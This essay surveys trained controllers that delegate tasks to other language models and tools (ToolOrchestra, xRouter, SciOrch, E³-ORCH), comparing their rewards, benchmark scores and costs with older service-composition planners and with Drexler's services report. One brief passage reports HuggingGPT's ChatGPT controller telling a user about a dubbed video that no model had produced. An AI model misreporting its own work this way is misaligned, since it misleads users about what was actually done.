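One argument that general models will replace specialists is that every extra model takes work to maintain. For *xRouter*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a controller at Salesforce that chooses among language models from several companies. They had to handle different data formats, failures and usage limits, and concluded that a few models from one family might work better than a varied pool. They wrote that for many applications, routing may not be worthwhile compared with using one capable model. A specialist therefore has to be noticeably better or cheaper than a general model to be worth adding, and it may lose that advantage when the next general model comes out.

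The main argument for still using specialist models is cost. A company that searches millions of photographs for one kind of object has little reason to pay for a general model's other abilities. OpenAI still sells translation and transcription models alongside GPT-Realtime-2, which suggests that some customers want a cheaper or more predictable product for a single job. Privacy can also matter, since a company may be able to run a small specialist on its own computers.

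Accuracy is a good reason to keep a specialist whose output a general model can't match, as with protein structures. It is also a reason to keep several general models. Guo and colleagues found that the best single model answered about 42% of the questions in their main benchmark correctly. A perfect controller, which picked a correct answer whenever any model gave one, would have scored 74% with three models and 89% with every model they tried.

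The 89% figure overstates what such a controller could achieve, because some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which no controller could tell from wrong guesses. The example question has ten options. If 16 models guessed at random on questions like this, at least one would be right 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81).

Specialist models seem most likely to remain in use where companies repeat one narrow task very often, or where the output is something like a protein structure. There is much less reason to keep a separate model to write an occasional caption or answer a question about a photograph.

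### How ToolOrchestra trains a controller

Su and colleagues, at Nvidia and the University of Hong Kong, wanted to know whether a small model could direct models much more capable than itself. They first tried prompting alone, giving GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B the same four models to call on 300 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields. They told both models to get the best results at the lowest cost. Qwen3-8B called GPT-5 in 73% of cases, while GPT-5 called either itself or GPT-5-mini, its smaller version, in 98%.

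GPT-5 was a poor controller. It scored 35.1% on HLE with only basic tools, such as web search and a code interpreter, but 21.2% when it could also call other language models. The researchers attribute the drop to its tendency to hand work to GPT-5-mini.

They therefore trained Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion parameters, to delegate. The resulting model, Orchestrator-8B, works one step at a time, like Visual ChatGPT, and can take up to 50 turns. Its list of tools includes GPT-5 and web search in the same format, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts.

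For the main tests, the pool contained:

- web search, a search of local documents, a code interpreter and functions for particular tasks, such as checking a flight's status
- GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B for writing code
- two Qwen2.5-Math models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters
- GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B for general questions

Su and colleagues ran each model on ten training tasks rather than using its publisher's description. Another language model then wrote a description based on the model's work and whether it succeeded. Qwen3-32B, for instance, was described as strong in biology and weak in chemical nomenclature. Ten tasks are few, but they give the controller some evidence of what each model can do.

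Training also required thousands of tasks whose results a program could check. Language models generated databases and tools for ten areas, including railways, restaurants and medicine, then generated 4,063 tasks with the correct actions for each. The researchers removed tasks if the listed actions caused errors, if language models failed them eight times in a row, or if they required no action. An attempt succeeded if it left the database in the right state, worked on the right entries and mentioned any information the task required. The researchers also trained the controller on an existing set of reasoning questions.

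The available tools and their costs varied across training examples. This was meant to stop the controller from learning to always favour the same tool.

The controller attempts each task several times, and each attempt earns a reward *R*. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares that reward with the others in the group:

*A* = (*R* − average *R*) / standard deviation of *R*

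Training adjusts the controller's weights to make the choices in that attempt more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if it is negative. The method limits how far one update can change the controller, and the researchers skip groups with almost identical rewards because there is little to learn from comparing them.

### The reward for delegation

The reward combines whether the answer was right, what it cost, how long it took, and whether the controller used the tools the user prefers. For each attempt, the program makes a list *M* with the number of calls to each tool, a 1 or 0 for success, the cost as a negative number and the time as a negative number. It then rescales each entry *k* across the group:

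*M*′ₖ = (*M*ₖ − minₖ) / (maxₖ − minₖ)

The highest value becomes 1 and the lowest 0. Cost is entered as a negative number, so the cheapest attempt gets 1. If an entry is the same in every attempt, the program sets it to 0.

A second list, *P*, holds the user's preferences as weights from 0 to 1. The reward is

*R* = *P*₁*M*′₁ + *P*₂*M*′₂ + … if the attempt solved the task, and *R* = 0 if it didn't.

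Suppose a user gives a weight of 1 to correctness, 1 to low cost and 0.5 to searching local documents, and 0 to everything else. The controller makes three attempts:

| Attempt | Correct | Cost | Local searches | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 20 cents | 0 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 |
| B | yes | 12 cents | 4 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 |
| C | no | 4 cents | 2 | 0 |

The average reward is 1, so training encourages B's choices and discourages C's. Attempt A answered correctly, but it was expensive and didn't use the user's preferred tool, so training neither encourages nor discourages its choices. C was the cheapest attempt but gets no reward for that, so the controller can't raise its reward by giving up early.

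The formula can raise the reward for each extra call to a preferred tool, even an unnecessary one, but it doesn't directly penalize calls to an unwanted tool. Su and colleagues give the example of an employee with confidential files who wants to avoid outside services. The employee's preference list gives a weight of 1 to local search and to two models that the company could host, and 0 to web search. A controller that used both kinds of search would lose no reward for using the web. A company that must keep files private would do better to remove the outside tools.

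### ToolOrchestra's scores and costs

The researchers tested the controller on HLE and two other benchmarks. FRAMES has questions that require facts from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles. τ²-Bench simulates customer service for telecoms, retail and airline companies. The cost and time below are averages per question for HLE and FRAMES:

| System | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
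| GPT-5, no tools | 23.4 | 66.3 | not possible | 6.2 cents | 4.1 min |
| GPT-5, basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 cents | 19.8 min |
| GPT-5, full pool | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 cents | 13.6 min |
| Claude Opus 4.1, full pool | 34.6 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 52.5 cents | 25.6 min |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B, full pool | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 cents | 18.3 min |
| Orchestrator-8B, full pool | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 cents | 8.2 min |

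Orchestrator-8B scored two to three points higher than GPT-5 with basic tools, at about 30% of the cost. The saving is much more impressive than the gain in accuracy. The lead on τ²-Bench is uncertain, because OpenAI reported 84.2 for GPT-5, while Su and colleagues got only 77.7 with their own setup.

The best evidence that training helped is the comparison with untrained Qwen3-8B, which had the same size and pool. Training raised the HLE score by 6.5 points and cut the cost by two-thirds. It also reduced calls to GPT-5 from six per task to 1.6, and the trained controller made more use of GPT-5-mini and local search.

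### Three other trained controllers

The other three systems also use small controllers, but they differ in what they call and what they learn from:

| System | Controller | What it calls | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolOrchestra, Su and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | language models, search, code interpreter | correctness, cost, time, preferred tools |
| xRouter, Qian and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 12 language models, or none | correctness, minus a charge for cost |
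| SciOrch, Guo and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | 16 commercial language models | correctness |
| E³-ORCH, Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | language-model workers with tools | correctness, cost, usable plans |

xRouter learns when to answer a question itself and when to pay another model. Its reward is

*R* = *S* × (*K* − λ*C*)

where *S* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *K* is a fixed bonus, *C* is the cost, and λ sets how heavily cost counts. As in ToolOrchestra, a cheap wrong answer earns nothing.

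SciOrch learns which model to ask about each part of a science question. Every attempt requires paid calls to commercial models, so Guo and colleagues use tree search to learn more from each call. At each point in a task, the controller proposes eight next steps, and the program keeps the two that differ most in wording. Both branches reuse the calls already made. The search then adds branches where the choice of next step seems to matter most, until the tree has 64 endings.

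Suppose the controller can ask either of two models to read a graph. If the first choice leads to a correct answer in 75% of the branches that follow and the second in 25%, the average is 50%. Training scores each choice by its difference from that average, so the first gets +0.25 and the second −0.25. This scores each decision separately, whereas ToolOrchestra gives one reward to a whole attempt, including any bad steps in a successful one. Charging for API calls in the reward saved little money.

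E³-ORCH learns mainly how to divide the work. It plans more at once than Visual ChatGPT, which makes single calls, but less than HuggingGPT, which writes complete plans. The controller sets one intermediate goal, or milestone, writes a short plan for it, and assigns each subtask to a worker. Independent subtasks run at the same time. The controller then reads a summary of the results and either sets the next milestone or finishes.

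Liu and colleagues also compare alternative decisions made from the same point and allow for small samples. Their reward for correctness is the probability that a decision has a higher success rate than one that failed every time in the same number of tries. A decision followed by one success in one try scores 0.83, and one followed by four successes in four tries scores 0.996, whereas a simple average would give both a perfect score.

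Unlike ToolOrchestra and xRouter, E³-ORCH can give credit for a low-cost decision even when it leads to a wrong answer, because it scores correctness, cost and the validity of the plan separately and adds the scores. Removing the cost reward increased the workers' token use by 24% to 82% and slightly lowered accuracy.

### What the other controllers gained

For xRouter, the largest improvement was over its own starting point. Qian and colleagues compared several models as routers on eight mathematics and programming tests. Simple averages of their results, for the version with the middle setting of λ, are:

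| Router | Accuracy | Cost compared with xRouter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, untrained | 74.5% | 4.7 times |
| xRouter | 72.6% | same |
| GPT-5-nano, untrained | 71.1% | 0.54 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 39.0% | 1.6 times |

Training turned a poor router into a good one, but GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap OpenAI model, scored within two points of it at about half the cost and without extra training. The GPT models mostly answered the questions themselves, so a developer might have done nearly as well by choosing one cheap general model. In a separate test on graduate-level science questions, GPT-5-mini alone scored 76.8% and xRouter scored 71.7%, at almost the same cost.

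Qian and colleagues had hoped that their router would learn to switch models after seeing a partial result, or refine an answer with several models, but it usually picked one model and presented the answer. They attribute this to too little exploration during reinforcement learning, but the limits they set probably contributed. They allowed at most three turns and prevented the router from calling several models at once. ToolOrchestra, which allows 50 turns, learned to make about eight calls per task.

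The choice of starting model mattered too, and a model that is good at solving problems is not necessarily easy to train as a controller. Qian and colleagues couldn't get Qwen3-4B to delegate well, because it kept trying to reason its way to an answer alone. The older Qwen2.5-7B learned to delegate more easily, but the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 failed. Guo and colleagues found a 4-billion-parameter model too weak to divide up questions properly.

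SciOrch answered 56.66% of its 240 test questions correctly in the run that Guo and colleagues emphasise, compared with 52.92% for Gemini-3-Pro alone, a difference of nine questions. Over five runs SciOrch averaged 55.17%, which reduces the gain to about five questions. It also cost more, at $10.42 for the whole test compared with $5.97 for Gemini-3-Pro. SciOrch is cheaper than methods that query a frontier model repeatedly, as the paper claims, but not cheaper than one call to Gemini-3-Pro.

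A fixed rule would have come close to SciOrch's result. The test draws its questions from two sources, and Gemini-3-Pro was the best single model on one and GPT-5.4 on the other. Sending the questions from each source to the better model for that source would have given 131 correct answers, or 54.6%. This comparison favors the rule, because an engineer would have to know in advance which model was better for each source. But it suggests that most of the gain could come from assigning one model to each source, without any decisions about individual questions.

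The choice of questions may also have helped SciOrch. From the smaller source, Guo and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five frontier models had answered correctly, and all five models were in SciOrch's pool. So for each of these questions, the controller could call a model that had already answered it correctly.

Liu and colleagues report more consistent gains. E³-ORCH beat the next-best system on all seven of their benchmarks, by 0.7 to 3.8 points. It saved time by running 16.7% to 40.4% of its workers' calls in parallel. It also achieved 1.16 to 1.59 times as much per token as the best competing system, though this measure counts only the workers' output, not the controller's.

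Using better worker models raised scores much more than using a better controller. On GAIA, a test of research tasks that require tools, the controller E³-ORCH scored 20.5% with Qwen2.5-7B workers and 45.7% with GPT-5-mini workers. The next-best controller scored 43.1% with GPT-5-mini workers.

### How well do trained controllers handle new models?

New models appear every few months, so a trained controller would be of little use if it could delegate only to the models it was trained with. Su and colleagues tested whether a controller could delegate to other models by replacing the language models in the pool with new ones, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemma-3-27B and two unfamiliar mathematics models. They wrote the new models' descriptions in the same way as before.

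With the new pool of models, Orchestrator-8B still beat the six other controllers tested, scoring 22.0% on HLE, 73.8% on FRAMES and 48.8% on τ²-Bench, and it cost the least. But its HLE score was down from 37.1% with the original pool, and its cost rose from 9.2 to 34.8 cents. Most of the other controllers also did worse, so much of the drop probably came from the new pool, which no longer included GPT-5. GPT-5 without any tools had scored higher on HLE, at 23.4%, for 6.2 cents.

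By contrast, all three scores stayed within half a point of the originals when the researchers used another provider's price list.

E³-ORCH used GPT-5-mini workers only in testing and still outperformed the other systems. This is a less direct test of choosing unfamiliar models, because the controller receives only labels such as "model_a" and rankings for ability and cost. It doesn't have to recognise GPT-5-mini or judge a description of it. The result shows that its way of dividing up tasks also works with stronger workers. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues added a third worker to the pool, and performance improved. MasRouter, another trained system, lost 7.8 to 9.0 points when they extended its pool or descriptions.

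Qian and colleagues added models such as Kimi-K2 and GPT-4.1-mini to xRouter's pool. xRouter's accuracy held steady or improved on four tests, but its costs rose because it chose more expensive models. Guo and colleagues didn't test SciOrch with new models or with questions from sources it wasn't trained on.

### A delegation policy stored in weights

Anyone can read much of HuggingGPT's delegation policy in its prompts and code, and a developer can change it by deleting a line, such as the instruction to prefer local models.

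Training moves part of this policy into the controller's weights, where nobody can read it as a list of rules. SciOrch's prompt template has no rule that sends physics to GPT-4o, but Guo and colleagues counted the calls and found that SciOrch sends 45.5% of its physics subtasks to that model. The preference looks sensible because GPT-4o, although older than most of the other models in the pool, was the best single model on the physics questions.

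Some of the policy for choosing models is still in the prompts. SciOrch's prompt includes instructions to send visual questions to one group of models and easy ones to cheaper models. E³-ORCH's planning prompt includes an instruction to pick the cheapest worker that is capable enough. But the controller has to learn what "capable enough" means, and nobody could have predicted from the prompt alone how its choices would change during training. The cheaper worker's share of calls rose from 59% to 75% on a set of mathematics problems and fell from 55% to 32% on simulated household tasks.

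Engineers can still influence a trained controller through its reward, but the effect may not be what they expect. When Qian and colleagues raised λ to make cost count for more, the router didn't always spend less. ToolOrchestra lets users state preferences in ordinary language, and it followed them better than the untrained models did, although that test also gave credit for correct answers.

Developers can remove a model from the pool if they dislike how often the controller calls it. To change when the controller chooses to call it, they may have to retrain the controller. Training SciOrch cost $254.20 in API fees and took about 27 hours of processor time on Nvidia H200 chips.

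## Which decisions did the language model take over from the engineer?

Anyone who combines several AI models into one system must make at least nine decisions, starting with which types of task the system will handle and ending with when it should stop. The developer who built a voice mode as a fixed chain of models around GPT-4 made all nine himself.

The table shows who makes these decisions in that fixed chain and in three later designs. HuggingGPT represents prompted controllers, ViperGPT represents systems that write programs, and Su and colleagues' Orchestrator-8B represents trained controllers.

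| Decision | Fixed chain | HuggingGPT | ViperGPT | Orchestrator-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which types of task exist | engineer | engineers | engineers | engineers |
| Which models may take part | engineer | publishers add models, code filters them | engineers | engineers |
| How to describe the models | no description needed | publishers | engineers | a separate language model |
| How to divide a request | engineer | language model | language model | controller |
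| In what order to run the parts | engineer | language model | language model | controller |
| Which model does each part | engineer | code makes a shortlist, language model usually picks | language model picks a function, engineers fixed the model behind it | controller |
| How to pass outputs on | engineer | language model | language model | controller |
| How to merge the results | engineer | language model | language model | controller |
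| When to stop | engineer | code, at the end of the plan | language model, within the program | surrounding software |

In all three later designs, a language model decides how to divide a request into subtasks, order them, pass outputs between them and merge the results, but it does not decide which types of task are available. If HuggingGPT's list of task types has no entry for estimating a speaker's age, ChatGPT cannot plan that subtask, even if Hugging Face has a hundred suitable models.

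### Where the designs differ

HuggingGPT's engineers gave up the most control over which models take part. Anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face, and it becomes a candidate if it has the right task type and enough downloads. The engineers wrote that rule but did not review each model that passes it. ViperGPT's engineers picked every model and fixed which one runs behind each function. Its language model, Codex, can decide that a program needs to find muffins, but it can't switch to a better object detector. Orchestrator-8B chooses more freely than Codex, since it can send the same question to GPT-5 or to a cheaper model.

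The designs also differ in how a run ends. ChatGPT sets the length of HuggingGPT's plan but can't extend it once the results are in. Codex can write a stopping condition into its program, such as the end of a loop. A run of Orchestrator-8B ends when the environment sends a signal or when it reaches the engineers' limit on turns.

Engineers still influence the language model's decisions through the prompt. Shen and colleagues varied the sample requests in HuggingGPT's planning prompt. When the samples covered ten types of task instead of two, the share of single-task requests that GPT-3.5 planned correctly rose from 43.31% to 52.83%. GPT-4 gained only about two percentage points, so a stronger planner seems to depend less on the engineers' examples.

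Engineers also shape a trained controller through its reward, but in ToolOrchestra they delegated part of that work to language models. GPT-5 judged whether the controller's answers matched the correct ones, since a name or date can be written in several ways. A second model generated user preferences and the matching reward weights, and a third checked that the preferences and weights were consistent.

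### Composition before language models

Programs chose services and arranged them in sequence long before ChatGPT. *Adopting Large Language Models to Automated System Integration* (Pesl, 2025) dates research on this task, called automated service composition, back more than two decades. Much of that research concerned web services, which are programs that other programs can call over the internet, for example to book a flight.

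The main obstacle was how providers described their services. They published interface files in WSDL, a standard format that lists a service's operations and the form of its inputs and outputs. According to a proposal that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published for discussion, such a file doesn't show what the service does or what it changes. *Bringing Semantics to Web Services* reports, for example, that Amazon's file labelled every input and output only as text. Programmers therefore relied on tutorials and sample code, and no software could use the interface without human help.

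Martin, Burstein and colleagues (2004), in *OWL-S*, proposed a formal language for describing services, so that software could find, call and combine them. A description in OWL-S covers four things, which for an online shop might be:

- inputs, the information the service needs, such as a card number and expiry date
- outputs, the information it returns, such as a receipt
- preconditions, which must be true beforehand, such as that the card is valid
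- effects, the changes it makes in the world, such as a charge to the card

One of the examples that motivated Martin and colleagues was arranging travel to a conference. In 2004 the user had to select the services, work out how to combine them, and make sure that someone wrote any software the services needed to exchange data. Martin and colleagues wanted programs to do this work using descriptions of the services.

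A formal description can still be false. OWL-S has one part for advertising a service and another for explaining how to use it, but does not require the two to match. Martin and colleagues imagine a service with a travel agent's advertisement and a bookseller's instructions. Software that selected it to book a trip would then have to supply an ISBN. Providers could also publish their own quality ratings, which users had to verify, much as on a model hub.

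OWL-S describes services, but a planner has to combine them. One such planner was SHOP2, from the University of Maryland, which won an award at an international planning competition in 2002. Nau, Au and colleagues (2003) explain in *SHOP2* that it uses two kinds of rules. An operator describes a single action with its preconditions and effects. A method specifies a way to divide a larger task into subtasks. The planner applies methods until only single actions remain. If it reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries another option.

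Wu, Parsia and colleagues (2003), in *Automating DAML-S Web Services Composition Using SHOP2*, connected the SHOP2 planner to an earlier version of OWL-S. Their translator turned each single-step service into an operator and each compound service into one or more methods. *HTN Planning for Web Service Composition Using SHOP2* (Sirin, Parsia and colleagues, 2004) gives a fuller account.

### Booking a trip with a planner

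Suppose that Ana wants to attend a conference in Lisbon and can spend €500. An engineer has written one method, which divides "arrange a trip" into booking a flight and then booking a hotel. There are two operators:

| Operator | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Book a flight | a seat is free, and the budget covers the fare | Ana has a ticket, and the budget falls by the fare |
| Book a hotel | Ana has a ticket, a room is free, and the budget covers the price | Ana has a room, and the budget falls by the price |

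A SHOP2 planning problem has three parts, (*S*, *T*, *D*). *S* is the initial state, here a budget of €500. *T* is the list of tasks, here only "arrange a trip". *D* is the set of methods and operators.

The planner applies the method and gets two subtasks. It then needs to know what is available, so it calls the search services while it is still planning. They return a morning flight for €320, an evening flight for €240 and a single hotel room for €220. The planner tries the morning flight first, which leaves €180. This doesn't cover the room, so it goes back, restores the budget to €500 and tries the evening flight:

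500 − 240 = 260, and 260 − 220 = 40

Both preconditions on the budget now hold and no tasks remain, so the planner returns a plan to book the evening flight and then the hotel. The failed attempt cost Ana nothing, because the planner calls services that only provide information but simulates those that change the world. A separate program makes the bookings once the plan is complete. The engineer could also have set SHOP2 to try the cheapest flight first, or to keep searching for the cheapest complete plan.

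Sirin and colleagues tested their system on a harder problem, in which a brother and sister had to arrange two medical tests and a follow-up appointment for their mother. The siblings preferred two tests close together, so that one of them could drive her to both in a single trip. If no such times existed, they would each drive on a different day. The planner found the best solution in every case tested, including one in which no nearby centres had suitable times.

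The services available online had no OWL-S descriptions, so the researchers wrote them. They also built substitutes for services that did not exist or that they could not reasonably use in a demonstration, such as one that would make a real doctor's appointment on every run. They wrote the possible ways of dividing the task in advance, including options for one driver or two. The planner chose among these options, found times that fitted and put the calls in order. Of the nine decisions, it took over the choice of services and their order, but engineers still worked out how a request could be divided.

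### What each approach needs and guarantees

This work let Sirin and colleagues prove a result for any set of OWL-S descriptions that meets certain conditions: a sequence of calls carries out a compound service, according to those descriptions, if and only if it is a plan for the translated problem. The planner therefore never returns an invalid plan, and it can find a valid one if one exists.

The conditions are restrictive. Services can't run at the same time. A search has to return the same result throughout planning, which rules out cases where another customer books the last room in the meantime. A single-step service can return information or change the world, but not both. The online shop in the OWL-S proposal breaks the last condition because it returns a receipt and charges a card.

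The proof also covers only what the descriptions contain. Suppose Ana's airline charges €50 for a bag, but the description of the booking service omits this fee. The planner returns the same plan, but after paying for the flight and bag, Ana has €210 left, which is €10 too little for the room. SHOP2's predecessor, SHOP, had a similar problem at a planning competition in 2000. Its developers made mistakes in the descriptions they wrote by hand for two subject areas, so the program produced some incorrect solutions and the judges disqualified it from both areas.

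A language-model controller could read about the baggage fee on the airline's website, even if nobody had encoded it. It could also suggest a train, although the engineer wrote no method for trains. But it might overlook the fee, or pay for the €320 flight before checking hotel prices. A careful prompt makes such mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

| | SHOP2 with OWL-S | Language-model controller |
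|---|---|---|
| Descriptions it needs | formal ones, with preconditions and effects | ordinary documentation |
| Ways to divide a task | engineers write them in advance | language model proposes them |
| A request nobody prepared for | no plan | a plan that may be wrong |
| Plan valid according to the descriptions | yes, under the stated conditions | not guaranteed |
| Result right in practice | only if the descriptions are right and nothing changes | not guaranteed |

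Pesl writes that the older methods always gave correct results, which is true only if the formal descriptions are correct. He also explains that few people used them because writing the descriptions was laborious and error-prone. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014), a survey, still includes a separate translation step because planning systems have trouble using standard service descriptions directly.

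Pesl instead proposes giving a language model a request and the services' existing documentation, and having it write the code that combines the services. The documentation is usually in OpenAPI, which specifies the format of inputs and outputs precisely but explains in ordinary language what each operation does. In a case study on cars, only models with more than 70 billion parameters solved any of the tasks perfectly, but even the much smaller Llama 3 8B came close to the researchers' own solution, so an engineer might have needed to make only small corrections. Another problem was that Spotify's documentation alone was too long for GPT-4o to process at once.

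Other researchers had similar results. *Initial Steps in Integrating Large Reasoning and Action Models for Service Composition* (Georgievski and Aiello, 2025) reviews nine studies that used language models to combine services. The combinations were often incorrect or invalid, so many of the researchers prompted the model repeatedly to improve them. In more than half of the studies, users also had to supply technical material, such as OpenAPI files. Most of the language models were from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. Newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, but their plans still come with no proof of validity.

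Developers can recover part of the planners' guarantee by checking a language model's plan with ordinary software. Ma and colleagues did this in the m&m's benchmark, where they checked the tools' inputs and outputs but not their preconditions or effects.

A full formal description would add less for many specialist AI models than it does for a booking service. A captioning model, for example, doesn't change anything in the world, so it has no effects to describe. Its captions need to be accurate, and a planner can't prove that they are. The planner could prove that a plan ends with a caption of the right photograph, but that caption might still describe a tiger as a zebra. Test results are therefore more useful than preconditions to a controller choosing a captioning model.

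### How far does the model replace the engineer?

The language model has taken over dividing a request into parts, ordering them, passing outputs between them and merging the results. It has only partly taken over choosing models, because HuggingGPT's code makes the shortlist and ViperGPT's engineers fixed the models in advance. Engineers still define the task types in every design.

The language model's contribution is narrower when compared with SHOP2, a planner that could already choose services and put them in order. SHOP2 needed people to write out the possible ways of dividing a task and to describe every service formally. Language models have largely removed the need for both, which is a big change in practice because that work kept the older systems from spreading.

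Engineers also test a combination of models before anyone relies on it. This job isn't among the nine decisions, and ChatGPT did not take it over in HuggingGPT. The developer of the GPT-4 voice mode could test his chain, fix it and then use it for every conversation. HuggingGPT runs each plan for the first time on the user's own request, without anyone having tested that particular combination, and does not use the plan again.

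Pesl distinguishes systems that call services while they answer a user from those that produce a reusable program. With a reusable program, the language model takes over only writing the first draft. An engineer can still read the code, correct it and run it on test cases before putting it into service.

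## What does Drexler's report say about coordinating services, and what fits?

Drexler expected some AI services to coordinate others, though he did not predict a language model that reads a request and picks other models to carry it out. HuggingGPT's handling of requests fits what he wrote about coordination fairly well, but it fits less well with his account of where services come from. He expected developers to build mostly narrow systems, and some services to build new ones when nothing suitable existed.

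Drexler's report collects documents he circulated between December 2016 and November 2018. He admits in the preface that he made only a modest effort to harmonise their terms, so two passages on the same subject aren't always consistent.

### Services that manage other services

Software engineers often specify what a component must do and leave open how it does it. Drexler wanted to treat AI the same way, by defining a service as a useful behaviour and then asking what could supply it. Several specialised providers might together supply a complex service, and some providers might have the job of "aggregating and coordinating other service providers". HuggingGPT's controller does that job. A general language model can qualify as a service provider because the definition depends only on what a system does.

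In a later chapter, Drexler says a complete set of services would include this coordinating service, which would give people a seamless interface to all the rest and behave much like the helpful general agent that other writers had imagined. HuggingGPT is an early and clumsy version. The user types one message and gets one reply, even if six models ran in between. The interface stops being seamless when something goes wrong, as when ChatGPT reported a dubbed astronaut video that no model had made.

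Drexler also expected neural networks to use ordinary software for physics, image rendering and symbolic mathematics, through interfaces at least as good as the ones people use. This was a fairly safe prediction, and ViperGPT's Python programs and ToolOrchestra's code interpreter both fit it.

### The design-engineering example

The most detailed coordinated system in the report is a hypothetical one for engineering design. Drexler chose design because it seems to need exactly the kind of AI that worried people, one that models the world, makes plans and talks to humans. He split the work into layers and argued that no layer has to be a general agent. HuggingGPT has counterparts for some of them:

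| Drexler's design system | HuggingGPT |
|---|---|
| A conversational layer turns speech, sketches and gestures into an informal description | ChatGPT reads the user's message |
| A second layer turns the description into a formal specification and refines it | ChatGPT writes a task plan in JSON, once |
| The core proposes designs, simulates them, scores them and repeats | none |
| A shared library stores designs for reuse | the model hub stores models, but the program doesn't reuse plans |
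| AI-supported screening compares rival designs before anyone deploys one | none |

At the top level of both HuggingGPT and Drexler's system, software turns loose human language into something exact enough for other software to act on. HuggingGPT then makes one plan and runs it, so it lacks the core of Drexler's system, which would generate many candidates and discard the bad ones. SAGE, the 2026 controller that compares each result with the request and tries again, comes a little closer to Drexler's design.

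The two also differ in when their structure is set. Drexler's layers are the same for every design job, so developers could build and test each one in advance. He points out that human engineers already organise their work in roughly this way. HuggingGPT also has four fixed stages, but it assembles a new chain of specialist models to carry out each task.

### Is managing a separate skill?

Drexler devotes a chapter to the claim that broadly capable systems coordinate narrower ones. His main evidence comes from human organizations. A chemical company employs people who know organic chemistry, finance and mechanical engineering, and each group can learn and work without knowing much about the others' fields. They need a manager, but he argues that the manager's knowledge overlaps only a little with theirs.

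The trained controllers of 2025 and 2026 give this some support. Orchestrator-8B is far weaker than GPT-5 at answering hard questions, but when it could call GPT-5 and other models, it scored slightly higher than GPT-5 with basic tools. GPT-5 coordinated the same pool of models poorly. Skill at delegating therefore seems to be separate from skill at the task, though not completely, since Guo and colleagues found that a model with 4 billion parameters was too weak to divide science questions properly.

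Drexler's main machine example is a translation network from 2017 in which a managerial component sends fragments of a sentence to a few small "expert" networks, chosen from thousands. The experts all start with the same architecture, and during training they specialise in different features of language without anyone assigning them roles. He takes this as a sign that AI systems will divide labour even on tasks that look indivisible. That may be right, but the experts and their manager are parts of one network that its developers trained as a whole, so nobody can take out an expert and sell it as a service. The example therefore supports specialisation inside a large model at least as well as it supports a collection of separate models, and HuggingGPT is an example only of the second.

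### Matching while the system runs

The report also covers dynamic matching of the kind HuggingGPT does. Drexler observed that face recognition, image classification, Go and translation each used distinct networks. Something has to match each task with the right network. He wrote that this could happen when developers build a system or while it runs, and he expected practical systems to mix the two.

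HuggingGPT combines fixed choices with choices made during the request. ChatGPT picks an object detector during the request, while the released code sends every translation subtask to ChatGPT and picks the pose models by a fixed rule. The method differs from Drexler's suggestion of a map that places tasks near suitable services, and nothing in his chapter depends on a language model reading one-sentence descriptions. But he said the idea of a task space would still be useful if another technique worked better, so the use of ChatGPT is only a weak objection to the comparison.

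### Generality was supposed to be hard

Drexler's report fits the controller itself least well. In 2019 he wrote that AI systems were specialised and that generality was "a challenge, not a default". He expected diminishing returns from extending one system to all of human knowledge, and found it hard to imagine what that would mean.

HuggingGPT's developers chose ChatGPT as the planner when it could already translate, summarise, converse and plan. They needed this breadth because a planner has to understand requests about photographs, recordings and invoices. HuggingGPT therefore has a coordinating service, as Drexler expected, but that service is a broad system of a kind he had thought unlikely.

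This weakens one of his two reasons for combining services. That reason was that each system is narrow, so anyone who wants broad ability has to combine several. It mostly no longer applies, at least for text, images and speech. His other reason, that specialists learn and work more efficiently, still holds for narrow tasks that are performed often and for outputs such as protein structures.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in January 2019, in his LessWrong summary of Drexler's report. He thought deep learning had shown that a single system trained on a whole task usually beats a structured one. He expected modular services to come first, because they need less computing power, and integrated systems to replace them one task at a time. Drexler replied by email that the single system only looks simpler because its mechanism is hidden.

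Voice assistants support Shah's view, since GPT-4o replaced a chain of models with one network. Single models have also largely replaced chains for captioning images and answering questions about them. The evidence from trained controllers is more favourable to Drexler, since Orchestrator-8B got its results at about 30% of the cost of GPT-5 with basic tools. But it mostly calls other general models, so its results support dividing work among systems but only weakly support making those systems narrow.

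Another commenter on Shah's post, jvmncs, suggested that some parts of a network of services could be trained together. For example, several services could share one language model and send their errors back to improve it. Shah broadly agreed, but expected the parts to become harder for people to interpret as they adapted to one another. ToolOrchestra is mostly modular. Su and colleagues trained the controller but not GPT-5 or the other hosted models, and the parts communicate in text.

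### Building services and using them

Drexler keeps the development of an AI system separate from its use. A translation service does not need to contain the machinery that trained it, and developers can test a stable product thoroughly before they release it.

HuggingGPT fits this literally, because it doesn't retrain anything, but in another sense it blurs the line. Drexler's list of jobs in an automated development process includes modelling human concerns, interpreting what people ask for, suggesting an implementation, asking for clarification, building and testing the system, monitoring it, assessing feedback and upgrading it. HuggingGPT interprets the request, suggests an implementation and then runs it on the user's files. It has no stage for asking what the user meant, and it doesn't test a plan before running it on the request.

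ToolOrchestra is closer to what Drexler described. Su and colleagues finished training the controller before testing it, and used language models throughout its development, from generating the training tasks to judging the answers. This is a small example of AI services helping to develop another AI service in the laboratory, before any user was involved.

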